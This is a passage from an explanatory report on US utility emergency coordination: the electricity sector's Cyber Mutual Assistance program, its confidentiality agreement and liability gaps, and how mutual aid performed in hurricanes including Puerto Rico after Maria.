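Emergency powers help little without people who know when to use them. For utilities, those people work mainly in the Department of Energy's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). Aaronson called CESER the industry's primary government partner on energy security and said his members benefited from the relationship every day.

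He also praised the Energy Threat Analysis Center, where analysts from energy companies work alongside government experts, sometimes with classified information. The center grew from four utility partners to seventeen in five years, and its findings are available to the whole sector. Aaronson wanted Congress to write the center's mission into law and provide "legal tools" for discussing extremely sensitive topics, so utilities seem to want more legal protection than the partnership gives them.

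Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending out fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in federal staff and money for cybersecurity. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reported that many infrastructure operators lost access to threat intelligence and cyber support after CIPAC ended. A source told the outlet that Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, was sympathetic to operators who felt abandoned and that he wanted to repair the relationship. Electric utilities were probably better protected from these losses than most operators, because their main partner is in a different department.

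In 2026, some large operators formed their own group, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, partly because federal support had weakened. Its plans include procedures for keeping critical services running through a widespread emergency. Its leaders said it would complement the sector councils and the existing centers for sharing threat information.

Electricity, finance and communications already worked together through their Tri-Sector group, which followed the presidential advisory panel's plan for chief executives to meet their federal counterparts. The Alliance, by contrast, is meant to be useful even when the government does less.

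Brian Harrell, a former CISA assistant director for infrastructure security, warned that industry groups without federal oversight lack the government's intelligence and the antitrust immunity that earlier arrangements relied on. He may have overstated the antitrust problem for cyber threats, because the 2015 Act covers sharing between companies while it is in force, but the Act would not cover an agreement on which companies get scarce fuel first in a long blackout. Intelligence is harder to replace, because companies can pool what they see on their own networks but cannot intercept a foreign military's communications or declassify a warning. The Alliance's leaders acknowledged these limits and argued that the Alliance could still play a productive role.

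## How does Cyber Mutual Assistance work, and has it been used?

Cyber Mutual Assistance (CMA) is the council's program through which utilities lend one another cyber experts, equipment and advice. It began in 2016, and its members now serve most US electricity and gas customers. They use it to warn one another about threats. There is much less public evidence that one utility has sent its experts to help another recover from an attack, though the program's confidentiality rules would tend to keep such help out of public view.

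### Why storm aid was not enough

The ESCC said in April 2017 that the idea for Cyber Mutual Assistance came from "major destructive cyber incidents overseas" and from exercises in North America. It didn't name the incidents, but the attack on Ukrainian power companies was probably one of them, since the council cited it that June as a reason to plan for running a damaged grid.

According to the *Cyber Mutual Assistance Workshop Report* (Monken, Maymi and colleagues, 2018), the regional groups that arranged storm aid had already worked out legal and financial terms for lending, but they handled only routine resources such as bucket trucks, line workers, poles and wires. The report describes a workshop held at West Point in March 2016, three months before the date on the CMA agreement. The Army Cyber Institute hosted it, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute led the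 discussion and later published the results. The 35 attendees came from utilities, the military, government laboratories, a bank and elsewhere. A speaker from the Edison Electric Institute presented the work of a CMA working group, so the program was already taking shape.

The people a utility would want to borrow are scarce. According to the American Public Power Association's cyber guide, a large utility may have dozens of staff with formal roles in responding to a cyberattack, but at a small one the response often falls to two to five IT staff and managers. Workshop participants named 52 distinct skills that an attack could require. Thirty, such as malware analysis and digital forensics, matched the federal government's standard list of cyber jobs, so a utility could in principle hire for them anywhere. Ten others concerned the equipment that runs the grid and were missing from the federal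 list. The remaining 12 included leading a mixed team, dealing with vendors and keeping a written record of the responders' actions. Monken and colleagues thought utilities should fill some of these gaps themselves before a crisis instead of counting on a partner.

A utility asked for help may also be under the same attack. A hurricane leaves utilities outside its path free to send crews, but a flaw in widely used software can expose utilities in many regions at once. Workshop participants listed similarities between utilities' control systems as something an attacker could exploit. A utility with skilled staff may not want to lend them out until it knows its own systems haven't been compromised.

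Cyber assistance also requires more sensitive access than repairing poles and wires that anyone can see from the road. A visiting cyber expert may see network maps, passwords and every weakness the attacker found. Mistakes can also do more harm than in an office network, because installing a software patch on a substation's control system might cut power to the area. One workshop participant asked, "Who can I let into my system?" and wondered about compliance with NERC's mandatory security standards. Those standards cover personnel as well as equipment, so letting in someone the utility has not vetted might break the rules. Another participant pointed to the standards' allowance for exceptional circumstances, which might relax them in an emergency.

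Participants raised other legal limits, including federal and state antitrust law, customers' privacy and the duty to report breaches to regulators. They also asked whether the military's cyber teams could help. Monken and colleagues concluded that only the Secretary of Defense or the president could approve such help, and they advised companies to keep going to the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Other utilities were therefore one of the few sources of people who understood the grid and could come without federal approval.

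### Joining and asking for help

Joining is free, and utilities are supposed to join before they need help. To join, they sign the program's confidentiality agreement and name a CMA coordinator. The council first opened the program to any organization that supplied electricity or materially supported its supply, and by 2019 gas companies could also join. New members get playbooks and cyber tools, according to the American Public Power Association's 2026 graphic *What Is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* The association's sign-up page also lists two in-person meetings a year for training, exercises and getting to know one another.

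The ESCC wanted each utility's coordinator to be a senior employee who could act on the utility's behalf and who had, or managed people with, skills in both office computing and control systems. The coordinator decides what help to ask for and must know what the utility could lend. Two coordinators with this authority can settle a loan by phone, even on a weekend. However, a utility with three IT staff will have few people who meet these requirements.

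A small utility can therefore name a proxy, such as a larger utility or a joint action agency (a body that public power utilities set up to buy power or services together). The proxy also signs the confidentiality agreement. It can attend meetings and pass on requests, but according to the American Public Power Association, it cannot make commitments for the utility.

When a member wants help, its coordinator can contact one, several or all of the other coordinators, or a committee of them. Members may ask for help with a threat they expect as well as an attack that has already happened. The association's guide leaves the decision to ask for help to senior management. It also recommends settling in advance when staff may tell anyone outside the organization about an incident, which would save hours when one occurs.

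Members can choose whether to respond to a request for help. Those that respond can provide people, equipment or services, and the ESCC described the help as advisory and short-term. Helpers can often work by video from their own offices, whereas crews responding to a storm may need days to drive in.

Once someone has volunteered, the two utilities have to agree on terms. The program's public documents set only one, that the recipient reimburses the helper's relevant costs and expenses. They don't set a rate for a malware analyst's time or specify whether the analyst's normal salary counts as an expense. Workshop participants had wanted a playbook covering legal agreements, staffing, team makeup and a standard briefing for outsiders who know nothing about the host's systems. The program now has a step-by-step playbook on its member portal, and it may well cover such questions.

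### What the agreement keeps secret

Every member signs the same five-page contract, the ESCC's *Mutual Non-Disclosure and Use of Information Agreement* (June 15, 2016). The contract deals only with information, and its opening describes the signatories as helping the council develop one or more ways to provide emergency cyber assistance. Utilities evidently needed confidentiality before they could discuss the program's design.

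The agreement that members sign defines confidential information very broadly. It covers anything a member discloses through the program, before or after signing, and any analysis that comes out of a request for help. It also covers anything a helper sees on a computer screen or hears in conversation, lists compiled from several members' information, and the requests and offers of help themselves.

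Members may use what they learn only for the program and may not pass it to third parties without permission from the member it came from. A large exception lets a member use the information and share it internally "as deemed necessary to respond to an actual or threatened cyber emergency" that could put its own systems at risk. For example, if a member helping another finds that the attacker got in through a certain server, it can check its own servers immediately. The contract does not specify who decides what is necessary, so presumably each member decides for itself.

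This exception gives members a selfish reason to help, since the helper gets an early look at an attack that may reach it next. Utilities can accept it because they rarely compete for customers, but an AI version of the agreement might need a narrower exception. The exception does not cover warning others, so a helper can tell the E-ISAC or a neighboring utility outside the program what it has found only if the victim consents, the law requires it or the helper learned it some other way. The victim can report the attack itself, and the industry's guides urge it to, but a victim busy responding to the attack could be slow to do so.

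The agreement also sets deadlines for when secrecy breaks down or a member leaves:

| Event | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| A court or agency demands information | Tell the other members in writing within five business days, then wait seven business days before complying |
| Someone files a public records request | Immediately tell the members whose information it covers |
| Information leaks | Immediately tell the member it came from, in writing, and help to recover it |
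| The member withdraws | Give ten days' written notice, then return or destroy the information |

The waiting period gives the other members time to challenge a demand in court. Read literally, the notice requirement covers every member, not only those whose information is at stake, so the whole program could learn from a single subpoena that a utility was in legal trouble. The public records rule matters most to city-owned utilities, which often have to answer records requests from reporters and residents. A lawyer for the utility must give a written opinion on what the law requires it to release, and the utility must help other members fight the request if they want to.

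Members can withdraw easily, but their confidentiality duties last for another ten years. Amending the agreement requires written consent from all existing members. That may have been manageable in 2016, but with more than 190 members, one refusal or unanswered request could block an amendment. Members can presumably get around this by signing separate agreements on subjects the contract does not cover.

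### Who pays if a helper breaks something?

The 2016 agreement does not assign the loss to either side if a visiting expert wipes a server that held the only good copy of the host's billing records. It has no terms on insurance, damage or how a helper gets access to the host's systems. At the March 2016 workshop, one participant had listed indemnification, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses, among the legal questions to resolve.

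One clause does offer a helper some protection. Information that members share carries no warranty, and the member receiving it is "not entitled to rely on" its accuracy. This covers a helper's analysis, so a host that followed bad advice would have a weaker case against the helper. The clause would probably not protect an expert who entered a wrong command on the host's systems, which may be one reason the council describes the help as advisory. If the host's own staff enter every command, it is easier to argue that the host remained responsible.

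The rules for storm aid do not clearly fill the gap. The principles that accompany the American Public Power Association's *National Mutual Aid Agreement* (2024) cover reimbursement but "DO NOT address allocation of risk and liability". For investor-owned companies, an emergency assistance agreement from the Edison Electric Institute (EEI) sets liability and indemnification provisions for both the company requesting help and the one giving it. It is unclear whether these provisions apply to cyber help, and they would not bind a cooperative or a city that had never signed the agreement.

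The terms on liability may be in documents that only members can see. The American Public Power Association advises utilities to review "legal agreements" as well as the confidentiality agreement before an incident, which suggests that the program has documents it hasn't published. If no document covers liability, the utility sending help and the one receiving it would have to negotiate it during the attack or leave it to a court afterward. A large utility's lawyers may be reluctant to let it send anyone on those terms.

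### New York clears the way for equipment

Lending equipment can raise a separate legal problem because a utility may need state regulators' approval to lease or transfer its property. In New York, this could have left a utility waiting for permission to lend equipment while a neighbor's systems were down.

In February 2021, several of New York's largest electric and gas companies, including Consolidated Edison and National Grid, asked for advance approval to lease or transfer property to any CMA member in the United States or Canada. The New York Public Service Commission granted it on July 15 (Paul, 2021, *New York clears gas, electric utilities to share assets during cyberattacks*). The companies can share equipment for responding to an attack or replacements for equipment the attacker damaged. The approval also covers New York utilities that join later, according to Work Truck's *New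 York Utilities Unite Against Cyber-Attacks* (2021).

The commission had to consider whether a New York utility might give away something its own customers needed. It concluded that the program would not threaten safe and reliable service because members do not have to respond to requests. A program that required members to help might therefore have had more trouble getting approval. The utilities asked for approval before the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted fuel supplies on the East Coast, and the commission ruled afterward, when regulators were paying more attention to such risks.

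The order removed an obstacle in one state, five years after the program began. The petition sought permission in case of future attacks, and the order did not record that any utility had lent equipment. Utilities in other states may face similar rules.

### Who has joined

CMA's membership has grown. In July 2021, it included most of New York's major electric and gas utilities and about 155 other members, including regional grid operators. An undated ESCC brochure puts membership at more than 175. According to the ESCC, the program had more than 190 members by April 2026, which served over 85 percent of US electricity and gas customers.

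The figure in the undated brochure is also 85 percent, so the newest members are probably small. Large utilities account for most customers, and once they have joined, each new member adds little to the total.

Despite the 85 percent figure, CMA members would make up only about 6 percent of US electricity providers even if every member were one. The utilities outside the program are mostly small, and small utilities are the most likely to run out of experts in an attack. The requirement for a senior coordinator with cyber skills may deter some, and others may never have heard of the program. Cost is not the obstacle, and the cooperatives' association, NRECA, stresses that cooperatives of any size can join. The 6 percent may also understate the program's reach, since a joint action agency can represent many towns through a single membership.

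### A small utility asks for help

A 2021 attack on Delta-Montrose Electric Association, a cooperative in western Colorado, shows what a small utility might need. Early on Sunday, November 7, a dispatcher could not log in. Within 18 minutes, according to RE Magazine's *Not the Same Co-op* (2023), an intruder had disabled the phones, email, customer records, meter data and maps. The intruder also destroyed the cooperative's backups, which were stored miles away but on the same network. The power stayed on, but staff had to track outages on paper maps and could not send bills for November. Recovery took about four months.

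In this example, the same attack hits a city-owned utility that has four IT staff and belongs to CMA. The details below are invented, but the steps come from the program's documents and the industry's guides.

The staff disconnect the infected machines. They alert the police and the E-ISAC, then consider asking CMA for support, as ransomware guidance from the ESCC (2017) advises. The city's lawyer checks the insurance policy, because some insurers want notice before a client spends money. The coordinator has no email or office phone, so they use a printed contact list and a cell phone. A utility that kept its contact list only on its network would be unable to look up whom to call.

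She calls the joint action agency, which sends her request to coordinators around the country. She needs someone who has rebuilt the same login system from scratch, someone who knows the utility's meter software, and a few clean servers. Coordinators can answer a specific request like this more easily than a general one for cyber experts, because they can tell right away whether their own utility has the right person.

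One coordinator turns her down because his own utility runs the same software and is checking it for the intruder. Another offers two specialists who can help by video for a week. A utility in New York has spare servers and can ship them under the 2021 order. She agrees on expenses with each of the two offering help. A careful lawyer would also have them agree on who bears any losses.

On Monday the specialists watch a shared screen while the city's staff type. They trace the intrusion to a server that lacked the latest security patch. That evening they patch the same kind of server in their own systems, as the agreement allows. They are not allowed to warn a neighboring cooperative outside the program, so they urge the city to report the flaw to the E-ISAC, which can alert everyone without naming the city.

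After a week the specialists go back to their jobs. The login system works, but rebuilding the meter data will take months, and the city will have to hire a contractor to do it. A local newspaper then requests the emails about the attack. The city must immediately notify the utilities whose information is in the emails of the request and ask its lawyer what it has to release. Meanwhile, the two helpers send the city their bills.

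In this example, CMA saves the city some days at the start, when the city does not yet know what has happened and has few people to ask. CMA would not replace a contractor or an insurance policy. Delta-Montrose relied on a response team that came with its insurance, and later hired a security firm. It also contacted its main technology vendor, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. The magazine's account does not mention CMA. The cooperative may not have been a member, may not have asked for help, or may have had help it did not disclose.

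### What the record shows

The evidence of use is strongest for information sharing. The American Public Power Association's 2026 graphic describes alerts from members about attacks on their systems and staff briefings on new threats, and lists these separately from requests for emergency help. In an earlier guide, the association stated that members used the program proactively when industry or government partners identified a serious threat or software flaw. The association helps recruit members and gives no dates or examples, but its claims are believable because passing on a warning takes little effort and does not require anyone to open a network to outsiders.

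The program's own publications include no named case of a member borrowing experts. The council's April 2026 brochure gives the number of members but not the number of requests. The April 2017 description and the associations' sign-up pages explain how a member would ask for help but don't mention any member that did. Even so, a program with more than 190 members could well have handled requests in ten years that never became public.

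Little is publicly known about CMA's use, largely because the agreement makes both requests and responses confidential, so a helper cannot announce that it aided another utility. The victim may reveal its own request. The council's July 2018 emergency plan included a sample press release, reprinted by the American Public Power Association, with an optional sentence crediting CMA for additional expertise. But the victim has little reason to mention CMA, because customers might wonder why their utility could not cope, and lawyers generally prefer to disclose less about an attack.

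Utilities may also seldom need the program for emergencies. According to the association's guide, a utility often calls its equipment vendors and contracted security firms first, which is roughly what Delta-Montrose did. The council designed CMA for "surge capacity", meaning extra help when an attack is too large for one company to handle. The program would be most valuable if an attack hit dozens of utilities in the same week and the commercial firms ran out of people, but members would also be least willing to lend their own staff then. The council can test part of this in exercises, but not whether a utility would lend its best people while under threat.

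Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold names, but the council could still report how many requests members made each year, how many were answered and how quickly, without identifying anyone. The 2016 agreement may complicate this, because it protects lists compiled from members' information and requires the consent of every member concerned to release them. That consent should not be hard to get for a simple count.

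## How has the council performed in hurricanes?

Hurricanes test the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) more often than most other emergencies and provide the most public evidence of its performance. On the US mainland, utilities have repeatedly gathered tens of thousands of workers and restored power to most customers in about two weeks or less. The mutual assistance networks find and send those workers, while the council gets officials to clear obstacles that utilities cannot, such as closed roads and airspace. The networks and the council were not enough in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017. The island's utility waited six weeks to ask the mainland industry for help, and repairs took almost eleven months.

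### How a utility borrows line crews

Line crews set out for a damaged utility only after it asks for them. An investor-owned company that expects more damage than its own staff can repair tells its Regional Mutual Assistance Group, one of seven, how many workers it needs and what trucks they should bring. Other members offer what they can spare, and if the region runs short, the groups search farther away. In a large storm, the groups also work with the public power and cooperative networks.

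After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, the investor-owned companies added a national tier, called a National Response Event, for disasters too big for the regional groups to handle separately. According to the Edison Electric Institute's *From Superstorm Sandy to Today*, published in October 2017, the companies did not formally activate it for Hurricanes Harvey or Irma that year, but they used its framework for daily calls among the regional groups. New software for assigning crews also let two groups work through their requests on a single call.

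The groups have to decide which crews to send and which to hold back. Harvey struck Texas in late August 2017, and Irma reached Florida about two weeks later. More than 10,000 workers responded to Harvey, including borrowed crews from at least 21 states, while crews along the East Coast stayed in place to be ready for Irma. If each company had answered the first call it received, many of those East Coast crews would have been in Texas when Florida needed them.

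### Who pays, and who is liable

Utilities can lend crews quickly because they have already agreed on most of the terms. Under the Edison Electric Institute's *Mutual Assistance Agreement*, the company requesting help pays all of the helper's costs, including wages, overhead, travel and damaged equipment. This covers costs from when the helper first spends money, even if its crews are only preparing and awaiting instructions, until the crews are home, rested and have restocked their trucks. Payment is due 60 days after the final invoice.

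Under the agreement, the host tells the visiting supervisors what needs doing, and they direct their own crews. Visitors follow their home company's safety rules, but they normally use the host's procedures for switching lines on and off and tagging those that must stay off. A crew that misreads a tag could be electrocuted. The host arranges beds, meals and materials unless the companies agree otherwise. The visiting company can call its people home whenever it thinks that necessary.

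Liability falls mostly on the host utility. If a visiting crew carelessly drops a pole on a parked car, the host pays for the car, and if the owner sues the helping utility, the host pays for the defense too. The helper remains responsible only for gross negligence and willful misconduct, so its lawyers have little reason to delay sending a crew.

Public power utilities and cooperatives use a one-page agreement that leaves liability open. The helping utility sends its invoice within 90 days of its crews' return, and the host must pay whether or not it receives federal money. Many hosts hope that FEMA will reimburse them, which affects the paperwork. The American Public Power Association warns utilities to sign before a disaster, because FEMA wants an agreement in place before it considers paying for out-of-state crews. The association's optional guidelines call for signed daily timesheets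 and a record of who drove each vehicle, and they limit hotel reimbursement to shared rooms where available.

Helping is voluntary under both agreements. Companies help anyway because their costs are covered and because they expect to need the same favor later.

### What only the government can clear

A convoy of bucket trucks can be held up by things utilities don't control. States limit how long drivers may work and how much a truck may weigh. Police close roads into the disaster area, and aviation authorities close the airspace above it. Canadian crews have to bring their trucks and tools through customs.

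Tom Fanning, then chief executive of Southern Company and a co-chair of the ESCC, told a U.S. House subcommittee on November 2, 2017, that the council had held daily calls between affected companies and federal officials during that season's hurricanes. The calls covered requests for specialized equipment, how crews could re-enter closed areas, and flight restrictions that kept aircraft and drones from surveying damage. Fanning said that Energy Secretary Rick Perry joined every call and that the acting Secretary of Homeland Security often joined.

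The flight restrictions show why such a call is useful. A utility can fly a drone along a flooded line in minutes, while a crew may need hours to reach it by boat or on foot. At the same hearing, Texas congressman Pete Olson complained that officials had grounded drones checking levees near Houston during Harvey. A utility's storm manager would have trouble getting such an order changed, but a cabinet secretary can call the head of the agency that issued it.

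Other bodies also did this work. The Edison Electric Institute sought state transport waivers through a working group on moving fleets across state lines and through its contacts with governors and emergency managers. The council also joined separate daily calls that the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA ran for all the critical industries. Power for oil and gas facilities was a priority on those calls, and coordination with refineries helped utilities reconnect them sooner.

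Fanning and the institute were both describing their own success. Their account is specific and plausible, but neither said how many hours any of these interventions saved.

### The storms compared

The table gives rounded figures. Utilities and agencies count differently, so small differences between storms mean little. The worker totals for the mainland storms include both the damaged companies' employees and borrowed crews, because utilities usually announce one combined number.

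| Storm | Peak customers without power | Workers | Time to restore power | The council's own part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy (2012) | 8.5 million | More than 60,000 | About two weeks | None, as the chief executives' council did not yet exist |
| Irma (2017) | 6.7 million in Florida | More than 60,000 | About 10 days in Florida | Daily calls with the energy secretary |
| Maria, Puerto Rico (2017) | 1.47 million | About 3,000 from the mainland industry | Almost 11 months | Offered help and enlisted telecom executives |
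| Ida (2021) | 1.2 million | More than 25,000 | About 10 days in New Orleans, a month in the worst-hit parishes | Statement the day after landfall |
| Helene (2024) | More than 4.5 million | About 50,000 | About 10 days for most, longer in western North Carolina | Statements on work with officials at all levels |
| Milton (2024) | More than 3 million | About 50,000 | A little over a week | Statement on handling two storms at once |

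Hurricane Sandy is the closest thing to a baseline, because there was no formal council at the time. The industry gathered as many workers as it did for Irma five years later. Chief executives were already in touch with cabinet secretaries, though, and the Air Force flew utility trucks from California to New York. Afterward, according to the Edison Electric Institute, industry and government officials asked for a more formal structure.

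Florida recovered from Irma somewhat faster than the Northeast did from Sandy, but the council was only one of many differences. Florida's utilities had spent years strengthening poles and lines, and they had placed crews just outside the storm's path before it arrived. The institute also credited drones and smart meters, which report outages automatically.

Ida shows that the number of workers is a poor predictor of how quickly power returns. The response had more than twice as many workers per affected customer as Irma's, yet parts of Louisiana waited about a month. All eight transmission lines into New Orleans failed, and in the coastal parishes crews had to rebuild much of the local grid from the ground up. Extra crews help less when thousands of homes depend on one tower than when many small repairs can go on at once.

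The 2024 storms tested the system in another way, because Milton hit Florida 13 days after Helene. Utilities had to decide which crews could leave half-finished repairs in one state to wait for a storm in another. The ESCC announced that the industry was preparing for a "dual response" while rebuilding continued. Its statements during these storms and Ida show that it was active and coordinating its message, but they are weak evidence that it changed how quickly utilities restored power.

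### Puerto Rico: six weeks without a request

The Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), a public power utility with about 1.5 million customers, was already failing when Hurricane Maria hit. It was roughly $9 billion in debt, had entered a process similar to bankruptcy two months earlier, and had canceled its tree-trimming program to save money. Hurricane Irma passed on September 6, 2017, and PREPA used up most of its repair supplies reconnecting customers. Two weeks later, Maria crossed the whole island and cut power to every customer.

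PREPA's executive director told the Senate that it took nearly a week just to contact all of the utility's key facilities (Ramos, 2017, *Statement of Ricardo Ramos*). He said he did not call on mainland utilities because he believed PREPA could not meet the requirements for mutual assistance, such as housing for the crews.

Those requirements were real, since the host normally feeds and shelters visiting crews. Ramos said, "There were no logistics in Puerto Rico," according to Utility Dive. His own employees were short of food, drinking water and truck fuel. He wanted workers who could bring everything they needed, so on September 26 PREPA hired Whitefish Energy, a little-known contractor. Ramos said that only two companies had offered the immediate help he needed, and the other wanted a guaranteed payment of $25 million. Governor Ricardo Rosselló told reporters that PREPA did not have the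 cash for that bid, according to Fortune (2017).

A shortage of cash was a weaker reason to avoid mutual assistance, since the host utility pays after the work is done. Other utilities might still have worried about extending credit to a bankrupt one. But on the day PREPA signed with Whitefish, the president announced that the federal government would cover the full cost of emergency work for 180 days, which should have eased that concern.

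On September 30, FEMA put the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers in charge of federal repairs to the grid, a job the Corps had never done in a domestic disaster. The industry seems to have concluded that the repairs were the Corps's responsibility. In a statement carried by T&D World, the Edison Electric Institute responded that it, the American Public Power Association and the ESCC would "continue to monitor the progress" of the work.

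Peter DeFazio, a Democratic congressman, said Puerto Rico's governor had not requested mutual aid because FEMA told him not to. FEMA's administrator, Brock Long, denied this, according to ENR's *Puerto Rico Grid Restoration Plagued by Historic Problems, New Challenges*.

The council's leaders held Puerto Rico responsible. Fanning told the U.S. House of Representatives that the industry had offered help, but that PREPA "elected to pursue a different path" and the council "was not asked" to assist. Ramón-Luis Nieves, a former chair of the Puerto Rican senate's energy committee, agreed, testifying that the two trade associations had offered assistance from the first day and that PREPA lacked the will to accept it.

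PREPA made the formal request on October 31, two days after the governor publicly called for an end to the Whitefish contract amid an outcry in Congress. The contract's collapse apparently prompted the request more than any improvement in the island's ability to host crews. The heads of the two associations accepted the same day and named a contact at each (Kelly and Kuhn, 2017).

Experience in the neighboring US Virgin Islands suggests that the housing problem could have been solved. The utility there was also insolvent, and two hurricanes had wrecked its islands too. But by November 2 it had about 536 outside line workers and support staff, many of whom slept on naval vessels and cruise ships that FEMA had helped to bring in. It had about one outside worker for every hundred customers, while Puerto Rico that week had about one line worker for every 800, even counting PREPA's own staff.

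The comparison is imperfect, because the Virgin Islands utility had only about 55,000 customers, and a few ships could never have housed a workforce for all of Puerto Rico. But they could have housed several hundred line workers, who would have been a large addition in early October. Chief executives and cabinet secretaries can agree in one call to offer ships, fuel and food together with crews, and the council was holding such calls every day that season. It is unclear whether anyone on those calls proposed this.

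### The three months after the request

Asking for help sooner would not have solved every problem. *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, gives weekly counts of the line workers in Puerto Rico. Workers from the industry's mutual assistance effort first appear in the count for February 2, 2018, 94 days after PREPA's request and more than twice as long as PREPA had taken to make the request.

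Carlos Torres spent much of that time preparing for them. He had recently retired from Consolidated Edison, New York City's utility, where he had managed responses to major emergencies. The Edison Electric Institute sent him to the island with a Florida utility executive on November 3, and the governor made him Power Restoration Coordinator on November 22. Torres (2018), in *Update on the Restoration of Puerto Rico's Electric Infrastructure*, told Congress that PREPA had no incident command structure before the storm. Mainland utilities use one to decide who directs whom in a large repair effort. Several organizations had also surveyed the damage in their own ways, so they had no shared account of what was broken.

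Torres's team first had to arrange supply lines, housing and food. Management teams for PREPA's seven regions arrived in December. Nearly 1,500 workers and support staff from investor-owned companies began arriving in January, along with more than 1,000 trucks and other vehicles on almost 20 barges. In Florida, by contrast, crews had waited just outside Irma's path and started work once the wind dropped.

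Some mainland help had come sooner, under an agreement between states. The governor asked New York for assistance the day after landfall, and the first ten people went to assess the damage. GAO's count includes New York line workers from mid-November, and their number peaked at 366 in February. Utilities were less used to this arrangement, and its accounting rules and restrictions differed from those of ordinary mutual assistance.

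The following table, drawn from the weekly counts that GAO published, shows who was doing the line work.

| Week ending | PREPA and its contractors | Army Corps and its contractors | New York | Industry mutual assistance | Customers with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 3, 2017 | 1,344 | 491 | 0 | 0 | No estimate |
| Jan. 5, 2018 | 1,570 | 1,680 | 281 | 0 | 59% |
| Feb. 2, 2018 | 1,633 | 3,077 | 349 | 897 | 71% |
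| Mar. 2, 2018 | 1,509 | 1,273 | 334 | 787 | 89% |
| Apr. 6, 2018 | 1,457 | 468 | 134 | 0 | 96% |

Industry mutual assistance peaked in mid-February at 942 line workers, about a sixth of the total. The Torres figure of about 3,000 people over the whole effort is larger because it includes support staff and everyone who rotated through.

Repairs sped up after the crews arrived. The share of customers with power rose by 13 percentage points in the 30 days before February 2 and by almost 18 in the 30 days after. The Trump White House also said that progress came especially after Puerto Rico asked for mutual aid. However, the Corps nearly doubled its own workforce in January, so the borrowed crews account for only part of the improvement. They probably contributed more than a group of their size normally would, because the command structure that arrived with them also directed everyone else's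 work.

Most of them had gone home by early April, when more than 50,000 residents still had no power. The chairman of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, *Update on the Restoration of Puerto Rico's Electric Infrastructure* (2018), pointed this out, and Torres defended the withdrawal. He said that the remaining customers lived mostly in the mountains, where only a few trucks fit on a narrow road, and that materials were sometimes scarcer than workers. On August 15, 2018 (329 days after landfall), PREPA reported that everyone whose building could safely receive power had it.

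### What the council did for the island

The council could not send crews to a utility that had not asked for them, but it took other steps. Six days after landfall, the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (2017) announced that it was working with utilities and federal partners to prepare for a long repair effort. Fanning also called senior executives at AT&T and Verizon to coordinate power and telephone repairs. He told Congress that the two industries had promised every level of support "whether it was even asked for or not", but he did not say what equipment or people this produced.

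Full federal funding for emergency repairs in Puerto Rico was due to run out in March 2018, while hundreds of mainland line workers were still there. On February 23 the president extended it by 60 days, and the council publicly thanked him, Daily Energy Insider reported. Torres said the extension let crews keep working without interruption. The extension mattered a great deal, but the council's thanks do not show that it secured the extension.

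The best independent history of the industry's hardest storm, by federal auditors at GAO, gives the council no separate role in the recovery. It describes a request that went through the two trade associations, followed by work under a joint command of PREPA, FEMA, the Corps and the industry's coordinator. This does not prove that the council was irrelevant, since GAO was reviewing federal agencies.

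### What federal auditors concluded

GAO attributed the difficulties mainly to island logistics, scarce materials, the utilities' finances and neglected grids, and federal agencies' unfamiliar role. FEMA had not expected or planned for such a large role in repairing a grid. The Corps had no contract ready for the work, and a losing bidder's protest delayed its efforts to bring in more line workers. The Corps' purchasing rules also made it slower than a utility at getting supplies. GAO made no recommendations in this report, but FEMA planned a standing task force on power with the Department of Energy and the Corps.

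These findings support one of the industry's main arguments for mutual assistance, that utilities already know how to hire, supply and direct line crews, while a federal agency that has to learn during a disaster will be slow. They also show that the federal government stepped in because nobody else was doing the job on the necessary scale in September 2017. The Corps and its contractors made up half of the workforce at the peak.

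Another audit gives some idea of the cost of doing without mutual assistance, which is hard to calculate. *FEMA's Public Assistance Grant to PREPA and PREPA's Contracts with Whitefish* (2020), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that PREPA had complied with federal rules when it hired Whitefish without competition. But PREPA had not checked whether Whitefish's price increases were reasonable. Whitefish first proposed $83 an hour for an apprentice line worker, and four weeks later the amended contract set the rate at $188. PREPA incurred more than $160 million in costs before the contract ended.

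PREPA hired a second contractor, Cobra, at $4,000 a day for each skilled line worker and their equipment. FEMA reimbursed more than $852 million of Cobra's costs without first confirming that PREPA was supervising the work closely enough. Mainland utilities charged only their costs under the agreement they signed with PREPA. Mutual assistance might have replaced some of this contracting in the first months and given PREPA a price to compare with Whitefish's, but it could not have replaced all of it, because no utility lends its crews for a year.

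Puerto Rico's grid remained unreliable after crews restored power. GAO reported in 2026 that outages there had become more frequent in recent years and that a total blackout in April 2025 lasted almost two days. Borrowed crews can repair storm damage, but they cannot make up for years of underinvestment.

### When line crews are the wrong help

The Texas freeze of February 2021 left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power, about as many as the largest hurricanes do. Most utility poles were still standing, but extreme cold had disabled power plants and the gas wells and pipelines that supplied them, just as people turned up their heating. To keep the whole grid from collapsing, the state's grid operator ordered utilities to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand. Some customers had no power for days, and the state later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

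Line crews from other states could repair the lines that ice had brought down, but they could not restore gas production from frozen wells. Utilities elsewhere could not send much electricity either, because Texas has few connections to neighboring grids. The useful federal tool was an emergency order, issued by the Department of Energy on February 14, that let Texas plants exceed their pollution limits to keep running. A council of chief executives can help officials decide on such an order quickly, but the order does not increase the supply of fuel when gas wells are frozen.

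Utilities had already faced a milder version of the problem during Harvey. A Texas utility regulator told the U.S. House of Representatives in 2017 that the trouble in Houston and Beaumont was mostly flooded substations, so borrowed crews had little to do there. Utilities restored power by bringing in mobile substations or waiting for the water to fall. Companies outside the storm area still helped in other ways. Within 20 minutes of a call, Fanning's company sent drones and pilots to look for survivors, and its Alabama subsidiary supplied machinery that could work in deep water.

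### Hurricane Beryl and the host's own preparation

Hurricane Beryl was only a Category 1 storm when it reached the Houston area on July 8, 2024, but it cut off power to most customers of CenterPoint Energy, the city's main utility, more than 2.2 million in all. Thousands of outside workers came to help, but some customers waited more than a week for power in dangerous summer heat.

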